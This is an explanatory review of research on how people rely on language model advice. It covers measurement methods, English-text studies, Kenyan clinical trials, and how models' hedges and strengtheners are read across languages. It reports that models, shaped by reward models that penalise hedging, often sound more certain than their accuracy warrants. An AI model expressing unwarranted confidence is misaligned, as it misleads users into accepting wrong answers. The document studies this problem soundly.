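# Human reliance on language models for decisions in other languages and with images or speech, and the limits of the evidence

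## What reliance is and how it is measured

Language models are computer programs that produce text in reply to text. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT and Claude, also take in photographs and speech. People use them to decide whether a contract clause is normal, which illness fits a set of symptoms, or how to answer a letter in a language they half understand. Researchers use the term "reliance" for acting on a model's output. They study when people follow a model's advice, when they override it, and how often either choice is a mistake. Most of the controlled experiments used written English. Much real use involves other languages, images or speech, and how far the results apply to those uses is an open question.

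Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Suppose Ana has a cold and asks a chatbot whether she can take a cold remedy and paracetamol together. The right answer is no, because the remedy already contains paracetamol. If the chatbot answers yes and Ana takes both, she has overrelied on it. If it answers no and she takes both anyway, she has underrelied on it. She takes the same double dose in both cases, so the dose alone doesn't show which mistake she made.

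Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and overriding incorrect ones, case by case. Always believing a chatbot doesn't qualify, even if the chatbot is usually right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on the subject, describes people who do this as merely complying.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour that an observer can see. Ana may distrust chatbots and still follow one's advice because the pharmacy is shut. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons besides trust that people rely on a system. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

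Under these definitions, what counts as overreliance depends partly on hindsight. If the chatbot is right 99 times in 100 and Ana has no way to check it, following it is sensible, but following it the one time it is wrong still counts as overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues also use a looser definition, relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, under which Ana's decision might be fine. Overreliance is easier to count under the stricter definition, which most experiments use.

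Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The term comes from aviation. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers both following a wrong instruction (a commission error) and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an omission error). Ana makes an omission error if she asks only about the dose of the cold remedy, gets a correct reply that doesn't mention other medicines, and never looks at the label. The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to stay aware of automation bias.

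### Counting the four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it. In an invented example, two groups have 100 people each, and each person has one yes-or-no question like Ana's. The model is right for 80 people in each group and wrong for 20.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, accepted | 72 | 64 |
| Right advice, rejected (underreliance) | 8 | 16 |
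| Wrong advice, accepted (overreliance) | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | 8 | 16 |
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 80 |
| Overreliance rate | 12 of 20 = 60% | 4 of 20 = 20% |
| Underreliance rate | 8 of 80 = 10% | 16 of 80 = 20% |

Overreliance is calculated as a share of the model's wrong outputs, and underreliance as a share of its right ones. Dividing group A's 12 cases by all 100 decisions gives 12%, which is how often the mistake happens, but that figure depends on both people's behaviour and the model's error rate.

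Both groups end with 80 correct decisions. A third group that accepted all the model's advice would too, with an overreliance rate of 100%. Final accuracy doesn't show this difference, but Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 studies measured it, more than any other behavioural measure. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes separating how often people follow advice from how well they tell good advice from bad. Group A follows the model 84 times and group B 68 times. The more informative difference is that group B is four times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice (80% against 20%), while group A is only one and a half times as likely (90% against 60%).

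This matters when the model gets worse. Suppose it is right for only 50 people in 100, and everyone relies on it as they did before. Group A then makes 45 + 20 = 65 correct decisions, Group B still makes 40 + 40 = 80, and the people who accept everything drop to 50. A test in a language where the model does well would have shown no difference between the three.

### How researchers measure reliance

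The table doesn't show what people would have decided without the advice. If Ana already believed the two medicines were safe together, the chatbot's wrong "yes" may have changed nothing. Researchers usually address this by having people answer first, then showing them the advice and letting them revise their answer. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did this.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran a typical example with 400 participants in the United States, who worked on logic questions from the American law-school entrance test and guessed the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues threw out the cases where the first answer already matched the advice, then computed two rates from the rest:

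- reliance on good advice = switched to better advice ÷ (switched to better advice + ignored better advice)
- self-reliance = ignored advice that was no better ÷ (ignored it + switched to it)

Overreliance is one minus the second rate. For the bean jar, they also used "weight of advice", which is the distance a person moves from their first guess divided by the distance between that guess and the advice. A weight of 0 means no movement, and 1 means full adoption.

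People answered 36.0% of the logic questions correctly on their own and 46.1% after seeing advice that was right half the time. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always gone with the correct answer when either they or the advice had it. Bo and colleagues also tried three remedies. Highlighting the words the model was unsure of and withholding its final answer both helped people resist bad advice on the logic questions, but people also seemed to follow less of the good advice, though that drop was not statistically significant. A plain disclaimer improved the balance between resisting bad advice and following good advice, but only on the logic questions.

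The answer-first design gives the clearest evidence that advice changed a decision, but it forces people to think before they ask, which many people don't normally do. Bo and colleagues argue that showing the advice alongside the question can produce artificially high overreliance, because crowdworkers have little reason to engage. That seems right for a student checking homework, but the higher figure may be more realistic for someone who opens the chatbot before forming a view. Ibrahim and colleagues raise another problem: in a long conversation, no clear point separates the person's own answer from the advice.

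Another design lets participants choose between relying on an answer and looking it up. In *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), participants saw a trivia question and only the opening of an agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They gained points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and got zero for looking it up, though points did not affect their pay. If the gain and loss are equal, relying makes sense whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. Participants never saw the answer itself, so they could only go by the epistemic marker, the phrase that signals how sure the speaker is. These markers include strengtheners, which express near-certainty, and hedges, which express doubt.

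The design isolates the effect of wording very well. Zhou and colleagues used it to show that people relied less on the same moderately confident phrase when it came from an agent that usually sounded certain. They therefore argued against judging models by calibration alone, meaning whether they sound as sure as they are accurate. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) later used the design with bilingual speakers in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* and found that hedges work differently across languages. The design cannot show whether people would catch a mistake, because no answer appears on the screen. It also gives only a reliance rate, and working out an overreliance rate requires the model's error rate from another source.

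Planted-error studies test directly whether people catch mistakes. Researchers include some outputs they know to be wrong and count how many people accept them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

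Those are large effects, and the comparison within each reader is strong. But their size depends partly on how many errors the researchers plant, and the rates tend to be high. The rate was 12 in 40 for the radiologists, and in *Is That Clear?* (2026) two of the three responses each participant received contained a single fault. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 US adults watch a diagram-drawing tool fail on one, three or five of ten tasks, then bid for the chance to use it on a task worth $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids fell from $0.27 to $0.24 to $0.21 as the number of failures rose. People who notice many mistakes in a laboratory may therefore become more careful than they are at home, in which case the study would understate everyday overreliance.

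Effectiveness trials give some people a model and others none, and compare the results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024 with 50 physicians. Those with a language model had a median diagnostic score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians without it. These scores don't explain why the physicians gained so little from the model. They may have rejected good advice, asked poor questions, hardly used the model, or accepted its errors along with its insights. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that outcome measures in general cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs the trial's result,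 but won't learn from it what to fix. Most of the randomised evidence on diagnostic support is also limited to static text cases or structured care tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

### A baseline in written English

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with planted errors that is a good point of comparison for studies outside written English. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta supplied an answer to each question. Kim and colleagues varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three clickable sources. Each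 participant saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was wrong half the time. Participants were not told this.

| Share of people agreeing with Theta | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta wrong (overreliance) | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

An explanation made people agree with Theta more often, whether its answer was right or wrong. Sources made people agree more often when the answer was right and less often when it was wrong, as one would want. The two columns with sources are the only ones where people agreed with Theta more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and even there the gap was at most 5 points.

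The high figures in the "wrong" row may partly reflect mistakes participants would have made without Theta. Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer unaided, so many participants probably leaned towards the wrong answer before Theta offered it. Kim and colleagues did not ask participants to answer before seeing Theta's response, so they could not identify these people. The differences between columns are safer evidence than the figures themselves.

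Whether adding an explanation to sources helps depends on how accurate the model is. With Theta, which was wrong half the time, sources alone led to slightly more correct final answers than sources plus an explanation (52.6% against 51.5%). If people relied in the same way on a model that was right 90% of the time, sources plus an explanation would lead to more correct answers, about 74% against 69%.

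People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This happened in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. The one about Brazil, for example, began with "yes" but then gave population figures, about 213 million and 430 million, that refuted it. People still agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradicting answers, compared with 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the contradictions arose by accident in three questions, and Kim and colleagues did not assign them at random.

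Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were also real and relevant, which users of actual systems cannot count on.

### What a change of language or modality can alter

A modality is a form of information, such as text, images or speech. Repeating Kim's experiment in another language or modality could change the results for three reasons, and each requires different evidence.

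The model may make more errors in languages other than English. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 81% in English and between 76% and 78% in French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, while a small open model fell from 59% in English to 23% in German. Those models are now old, and current scores will differ. But as with groups A and B, the same habits of reliance do more damage where errors are more common.

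The signals of doubt may also change in speech or translation. Kim's participants could click links and compare figures. Someone who hears the Brazil answer read aloud cannot click links, and has to remember 213 million until they hear 430 million to compare the two. A hedge translated word for word may convey more or less doubt than the original.

The user may also lose the ability to check. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the literature on automated decision aids and found that automation bias typically occurred in diagnostic tasks where verifying the machine's output was complex, even when people had only that one task. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to corroborate.

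All three can happen at once. Suppose Ana bought her cold remedy in Japan and photographs the packet to ask her question. The model may misread the small print, and its reply may contain no hint that the print was hard to read. She also can't check the packet for the word "paracetamol", as she could if it were in English. A researcher who found that people in her position took both medicines more often would still have to work out which of these changes was responsible.

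## How much of the evidence is written English, and why

Most controlled studies of how people use a language model's advice probably involve written English, but nobody seems to have counted them. Reviewers usually sort studies by task, model or participants' country. Country doesn't reliably indicate language, because a Dutch student may take part in an experiment in English, and a Korean speaker in Los Angeles may ask a chatbot for advice in Korean. The language of publication is also unreliable, because researchers often test people in one language and publish in another. Neither country nor language of publication shows whether participants were reading, listening or looking at a picture.

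### What reviewers recorded

Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 in which a language model supports a human decision. For each paper, they recorded the decision, the field, the decision maker, the model, and how it took part. They did not record the material's language or modality, so readers cannot tell from the review how many of the 113 papers used English or how many used only text. Researchers in this field may think of English text as the default.

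The 113 papers also contain less evidence about reliance than a reader might expect from so many, because Chappidi and colleagues included papers that describe a system designed for people to use but never tested with anyone.

Their review contains some hints about modality. They describe work that combines several modalities as "emerging" and give one example, which fed a model images along with text and tables. GPT-3.5, which handles only text, appears 19 times among the models in the papers they reviewed. Their own experiment shows how easily a reader could miscount. They gave GPT-4o, which can take in images, the written reports rather than the scans from 100 radiology cases, and asked whether each case showed a blood clot in the lung. Someone sorting papers by field and model might well have counted this experiment as an image study.

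Medicine has far more studies, though few of them observe anyone relying on a model. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 tested models on exam-style tasks and 1,857 used simulated scenarios. Only 1,048 used real-world patient data, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials (0.4% of all the studies). The review's headline figures cover realism, task, model and sample size, but not language or modality.

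In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of how clinicians using a model perform compared with clinicians working alone. They found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies and three preprints, and each of their main averages is based on two or three studies. On combined scores for diagnosis and treatment decisions, clinicians with a model did 4.88 percentage points better. But the prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result is expected to fall, ran from about 32 points worse to 41 points better. There are too few studies to compare English with other languages, even if the language of every study were known.

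### Where the participants live

Reviewers have counted countries much more carefully. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) reviewed 206 studies of how people respond to AI systems that give reasons for their outputs. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) looked at papers from FAccT, a conference on the fairness, accountability and transparency of AI. They also used data that Linxen and colleagues had collected to recalculate figures for CHI, the main conference on how people use computers.

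| | Explainable AI, 2012–2022 | FAccT, 2018–2022 | CHI, 2016–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with usable country information | 107 | 128 | 1,076 |
| Only Western participants | 87 (81%) | 108 (84%) | 817 (76%) |
| Western and non-Western participants | 11 (10%) | 11 (9%) | 62 (6%) |
| Only non-Western participants | 9 (8%) | 9 (7%) | 197 (18%) |

The first column uses a slightly different category from the others, which covers countries that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD).

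These percentages leave out the many papers that did not report where their participants were from. Another 99 explainable-AI studies gave no country. If all 99 had only Western participants, the true share would be 90%, and if none did, it would be 42%. At CHI, only 1,076 of the 2,768 papers with human subjects reported where those people were from.

The FAccT figure is also much less relevant to reliance than it looks. Of the 128 papers, 90 used only existing datasets, such as income records from a US national survey or the credit records of 1,000 Germans. Septiandri and colleagues count the people in those records as participants, although those people never saw advice from an AI system. The explainable-AI figure is more useful because participants in those studies responded to AI outputs. But Peters and Carman's search ended in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, so the figure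 doesn't cover participants in research on today's chatbots.

Western participants don't necessarily work in English. Among the 107 explainable-AI papers with a known country, the United States appears in 53, the United Kingdom in 13 and Germany in 12. The United States and United Kingdom therefore account for at most 66 papers, or 62%, compared with 81% for the West as a whole. Canada, Australia and others might add a few. Some non-Western studies may also be in English. India appears in eight FAccT papers, and a study there could easily be in English.

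McCullum, Agassi and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Gains of LLMs With Humans*, found 1,567 studies comparing language models with human experts and used the countries of the authors' institutions as evidence about language. The United States ranked first and China second. McCullum and colleagues concluded that most of the research comes from English-speaking countries, which seems at odds with China's rank. An institution's country also doesn't determine the language of a study, since a researcher in Shanghai can test a model on American exam questions.

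Readers often can't recover the missing detail from the studies' conclusions. Peters and Carman found that 63 of the 87 papers with only Western participants drew conclusions about "users", "people" or "humans" in general.

### A Kenyan study in written English

The largest study of a language model in everyday African primary care would count as non-Western in any of these tallies, but its records were in English. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In early 2025 it gave half of these clinicians a tool called AI Consult, built on GPT-4o. Each time a clinician finished a part of the patient's record, the tool read the record so far and showed a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal came with an explanation that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing but could ignore.

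*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) includes six example records, and in all six the clinician's notes and AI Consult's replies are in English. In one, a clinician diagnosed a vomiting two-year-old with tonsillitis. AI Consult flagged anaemia in the child's blood test, and the clinician added that diagnosis. Some of Penda's patients may well have spoken Swahili to the clinician, who would then have translated their words for the record. AI Consult worked only from that record, so the study is evidence about written English, whatever language people spoke.

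The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians rate a random sample of 5,666, without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. Those who did made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is an impressive result in ordinary clinics, but OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters also judged written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

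Clinicians did not rely on the tool much at first. Penda tracked how often visits ended with a red alert unresolved, including visits with clinicians who had no access to the tool, for whom it ran invisibly. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer unresolved than those who couldn't. Penda's staff thought the alerts were generally good, so they began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues, and the gap widened. The clinicians, tool and language were the same, but reliance changed because managers intervened. Someone comparing two countries could easily mistake the effect of such an intervention for a difference of culture or language.

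Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later randomised trial at Penda, in which 9,691 patients saw 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI tool and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial could have detected a halving of treatment failures, so it rules out a very large benefit but leaves a modest one possible.

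An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decision to follow or not follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Since only 82 alerts received a lower rating, at least 634 of the unjustified decisions involved good advice. Clinicians fully followed the advice in at most 195 of those, so in at least 439 cases, or 44% of the alerts, they wrongly set aside some or all of a good recommendation. This looks like underreliance on a large scale, though "partly followed" advice is hard to classify as either accepted or rejected.

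Red alerts can't show the opposite mistake, where the tool misses a problem and the clinician relaxes. Korom and colleagues describe three safety reports in which AI Consult failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one where a woman in her first trimester of pregnancy received a medicine she should not have had. They don't establish whether the clinicians would have been more careful without the tool. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), another evaluation of AI Consult, found 118 encounters in which the clinician's final notes fully dealt with risks present in the first draft. These were 8.0% of all encounters and 12.1% of those where the clinician changed the notes. The two percentages imply that clinicians changed their notes in about two thirds of encounters.

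Penda's clinicians complained that the tool was poorly adapted to Kenya. They asked that it reflect Kenyan treatment guidelines and the drugs they could get. These problems arise from differences between countries and would remain however good the model's English was. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* describes AfriMedQA, a large set of African medical questions in English. Models also performed differently on its "African" questions than on questions derived from the American licensing exam, probably partly because diseases, symptoms and health services differ. A model that did worse on Kenyan questions in Swahili than on American questions in English could therefore have trouble with the language, the medicine or both. To find out which, a researcher would need to test it on the same Kenyan questions in both languages.

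### What English-language searches miss

Peters and Carman excluded papers that were not in English. Chappidi and colleagues used English search terms in two databases, the ACM Digital Library and Web of Science, and followed up references. Both approaches would probably miss a hospital study in a Chinese-language journal. Much of this research comes from China, so the number of missing studies could be large. Trials in Chinese hospitals have also appeared in English-language journals, and a reviewer who recorded only the language of publication would count those as English.

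Most controlled experiments on reliance that turn up in English-language searches seem to use written English, which is a safer claim than that most studies cover only English text. The evidence for this is indirect: many participants live in the United States, many of the models handled only text, and reviewers describe work with images as new. Someone could replace this inference with a count fairly easily by going back through the 113 papers and recording the language and medium each one used.

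The claim is also much weaker for older research on automated advice. Explainable-AI systems often highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a decision, and researchers were testing such systems on people well before ChatGPT. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also used images and planted errors. There is little research on people using images or speech with a language model that answers in sentences.

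### Why researchers keep using English text

Researchers mostly study the people around them. In the CHI data, 81.2% of papers had participants from the country where the authors worked. Recruiting online doesn't necessarily make samples more international. Of the 206 explainable-AI studies, 60 used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and Peters and Carman cite an estimate that 80% of its workers are in the United States. Only 19 used Prolific, a similar service that Peters and Carman recommend for its more varied participants.

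Comparing languages is difficult even when researchers can recruit from many countries. To test whether people follow a hedged answer more readily in Japanese than in English, researchers would ideally show both versions to the same people. But few people read both languages well, and those who do may be unusual, since reading a lot of English may have given them English habits of interpreting doubt. Two groups who each speak one language are easier to find, but they will probably differ in other ways, such as how often they use chatbots. Rathi and colleagues tested models in Mandarin, but their experiment with people covered only English, French, German and Japanese. This may be because Western recruitment sites have too few Mandarin speakers.

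Access to the models is another obstacle. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, yet its models make up 65.7% of the models in Chen and colleagues' review and 112 of the 236 in Chappidi and colleagues'. Researchers in China can study good Chinese models instead, but if they find that people there rely on advice more than Americans do, the difference may come from the model rather than the people or the language.

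Test questions are also much easier to find in English. Bo and colleagues could take logic questions from the American law-school entrance test, which came with official answers. Anyone repeating the experiment in Turkish would have to translate the questions, then check that each one still had the same answer and was about as hard. Even AfriMedQA, built to represent African medicine, is in English. It is also easier to find people to judge the results when the records are in English. Korom and colleagues had 108 raters from around the world, only 29 of them from Kenya. Raters for notes in Swahili would have had to come from a much smaller pool.

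ChatGPT handled only text when it launched in November 2022, and gained images and speech later. An experiment can take years to go from design to publication. In Chappidi and colleagues' review, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 together appear 49 times and the newer GPT-4o 22 times. Researchers who add languages or modalities need more time, and the model they are testing may be discontinued before they finish. McCullum and colleagues found that 54% of the models in their set of studies had already been discontinued or renamed.

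Images also make it harder to establish the right answer, which a planted-error study depends on. Anyone can look up whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Medical judgements are harder to establish, even in writing. Korom and colleagues gave their raters training and model answers, but agreement between the raters was still only fair. With a photograph of a rash, a researcher may need a biopsy result or a panel of dermatologists, and if the picture is too blurred, even those may not settle what a careful person should have seen. Describing the rash in a paragraph is much quicker, but the experiment then becomes another study of written text.

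## The same people reading a model's hedges in English, French, German and Japanese

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studied how language models express doubt in English and how readers respond. Rathi and colleagues extended this work by comparing each bilingual person's decisions in two languages.

### The English study

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The models expressed certainty or doubt in only about 5% of answers unless the prompt asked them to. When asked, they used strengtheners such as "I'm certain" more often than hedges. Of the answers with strengtheners, 47% were wrong, compared with 68% of those with hedges. The wording therefore carried some information, but a reader who took the strengtheners literally would often have been misled.

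Zhou and colleagues then showed 25 people in the United States trivia questions and the openings of a model's replies. Participants relied on nearly 90% of replies with strengtheners and nearly 90% of plain statements, such as "The answer is...", but chose to look up the answer for about 90% of replies with hedges. A model that uses neither hedges nor strengtheners therefore sounds confident to most readers, whether or not it has good grounds.

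In a further experiment, participants saw full answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had made the right decision. In the first 20 rounds, one group saw five confident wrong answers and another saw five hedged right answers. In the last 30 rounds, every confident answer was right and every hedged answer was wrong for both groups. The first group made the right decision in 86% of those rounds and the second in 98%, so a few early confident mistakes harmed later decisions more than a few needless hedges did. These figures are uncertain because each group had only about 25 people. Zhou and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants as likely spammers, which probably raised all the scores.

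Zhou and colleagues traced the models' confidence to the stage of training in which models learn from human preferences. Developers often use a reward model at this stage, a program that scores answers roughly as human raters would. The one they tested gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Training a model on such scores would teach it to avoid hedging. The effect may also reach languages left out of the training. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that models became overconfident in low-resource languages, those with little digital text, after training on examples that contained none of those languages.

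### How often confident answers were wrong

Rathi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, on 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions whose full version covers 57 subjects.

To get natural-sounding markers, the researchers asked ten speakers of each language to write phrases expressing certainty and doubt. They put the ten most common phrases into ten worked examples, half expressing certainty and half doubt, and had each model answer new questions in the same format. They repeated this with three sets of examples, which gave 22,482 answers per language from each model.

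Three raters per language then scored GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7 for certainty. A phrase counted as a hedge if most raters scored it 1 or 2, a moderate marker if most scored it 3 to 5, and a strengthener if most scored it 6 or 7. Agreement between raters was only fair to moderate, ranging from 0.26 in Mandarin to 0.45 in English on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the Llama models, Rathi and colleagues trained classifiers on these ratings, and the classifiers matched the human labels 78% of the time.

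Their main measure is the overconfidence rate, p(incorrect | strengthener), the share of answers with a strengthener that are wrong. For GPT-4o it was 11% in English, 15% in German and Japanese, 16% in French and 18% in Mandarin.

GPT-4o's confident errors were about 4 to 7 percentage points more common in the other languages than in English, but most of that difference may reflect lower accuracy rather than greater overconfidence, since its errors overall were also about 3 to 5 points more common. In every language, its confident answers were more accurate than its answers as a whole. The smaller Llama model did much worse. In German, 77% of its confident answers were wrong, when random guessing among four options would be wrong 75% of the time, so its strengtheners did not help a German reader identify correct answers.

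GPT-4o's phrasing varied far more between languages than its accuracy did. Where it used a marker, it hedged 59% of the time in Japanese, 9% in French and 4% in English. It used strengtheners 42% of the time in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. The worked examples were evenly split between certainty and doubt in every language, so they don't explain the pattern by themselves. The pattern matches linguists' findings that Japanese speakers commonly hedge, while German and Mandarin speakers use more strengtheners.

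One might expect all this hedging to protect Japanese users. Whether it does depends on how they read the hedges.

### What the bilingual participants did

Rathi and colleagues recruited three groups of 45 people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Each person was asked 30 difficult geography questions in each of their two languages, such as what the capital of Kiribati is. As in the *Rel-A.I.* experiments, they chose whether to rely on the model's reply or look up the answer. In each language, five replies had strengtheners, 15 had moderate markers, five had hedges and five were plain statements.

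Mandarin was missing because the models almost never hedged in it, leaving too few hedges to test. Recruitment would have been difficult anyway, because bots submitted so many Mandarin responses at the rating stage that Rathi and colleagues added a handwriting check.

People relied on strengtheners 78.9% of the time in Japanese, 66.3% in English, 61.9% in German and 54.5% in French. The Japanese speakers relied on strengtheners, moderate markers and hedges more in Japanese than in English. The German speakers relied on strengtheners less in German than in English, but treated hedges and moderate markers about the same in both. The French speakers treated markers similarly in French and English. People relied slightly less on plain statements in French and German than in English.

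The Japanese result matters most for chatbot designers, because a company that tested its chatbot's hedges on English readers could easily overestimate how cautious the Japanese version would make people. Because the same people read both languages, differences in age, education or experience with chatbots can't easily explain the result.

The percentages are weaker evidence than that comparison, because the English figure of 66.3% averages all three groups. French speakers relied on French strengtheners 12 points less than this average, and since they read markers similarly in both languages, they presumably relied less in English too. If their English rate was also about 54.5%, the German and Japanese speakers would have averaged about 72% in English. The 12.6-point gap between English and Japanese therefore probably overstates how much the language changed people's behaviour.

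Overall reliance also seems to depend heavily on who takes part and which phrases they see. In the earlier study, Americans relied on nearly 90% of English strengtheners, over 20 points more than Rathi's bilinguals. This difference between two groups reading English is larger than the gap between English and Japanese. Each bilingual group made only about 225 decisions about strengtheners per language (45 people times five phrases), so one unusual phrase could noticeably shift the result.

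### Testing the overreliance-risk formula

Rathi and colleagues combined the two halves of their study in a formula:

overreliance risk = reliance on strengtheners × overconfidence rate

For GPT-4o, this gives 66.34% × 11.26% = 7.5% in English, 8.7% in French, 9.5% in German and 78.91% × 14.85% = 11.7% in Japanese. If GPT-4o gave 100 confident answers in Japanese, readers would be expected to accept about 12 wrong ones. These percentages differ from overreliance rates, which divide by the wrong answers alone.

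The risk in Japanese is nearly 1.6 times the risk in English. The model's errors account for more of this gap than readers' reliance does, although Rathi and colleagues describe Japanese participants as more susceptible to overreliance. If people reading Japanese relied on strengtheners only as often as people reading English, the risk would still be 9.9%. If they relied on them as often as they do now, but the model's confident answers were as accurate as in English, it would be 8.9%.

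Multiplying the rates is also questionable because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. In *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on strengtheners 90.1% of the time for college mathematics and 83.3% for law. The markers' meaning can also shift between tasks. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) estimated models' confidence by asking them the same questions repeatedly and measuring how often the answers agreed. They then averaged the confidence behind each phrase. For GPT-5, these averages differed from the confidence behind new answers by 0.11 on the same set of questions and by 0.26 on different sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. "I'm sure" in a geography answer may therefore go with many more or fewer errors than in an exam answer.

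The formula also assumes that people accept wrong confident answers as readily as right ones, which the experiment couldn't test because nobody saw the answers. A real user who reads that Sydney is the capital of Australia might well reject the answer.

#### How often do strengtheners occur?

The formula applies only to answers with a strengthener, so its results don't measure how often users would encounter the problem. The table below weights those results first by the share of GPT-4o's marked answers that contained strengtheners, then by how often GPT-4o produced any marker. Since 59% of the marked Japanese answers contained hedges, at most 41% contained strengtheners.

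| GPT-4o | English | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk per answer with a strengthener | 7.5% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| Share of marked answers with a strengthener | 42% | 53% | at most 41% |
| Risk from strengtheners per marked answer | 3.1% | 5.1% | at most 4.8% |
| Share of all answers with any marker | 29% | 55% | 77% |
| Risk from strengtheners per answer | 0.9% | 2.8% | at most 3.7% |

When the calculation covers all marked answers, the risk is higher in German than in Japanese. The risk in Japanese could even be lower than in English, and would be if strengtheners made up less than 27% of the marked Japanese answers.

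Japanese may be highest again in the last row, but only because GPT-4o mostly omitted the requested markers in English. Rathi and colleagues removed answers without markers from their analysis. The last row counts them as harmless, which is surely wrong, because people rely heavily on plain statements. The English figure of 0.9% therefore leaves out most of the confident-sounding answers an English reader would see.

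A better measure would cover every kind of answer, including hedged and plain ones:

total risk = sum over all kinds of answer of (how common it is × how often it is wrong × how often people rely on it)

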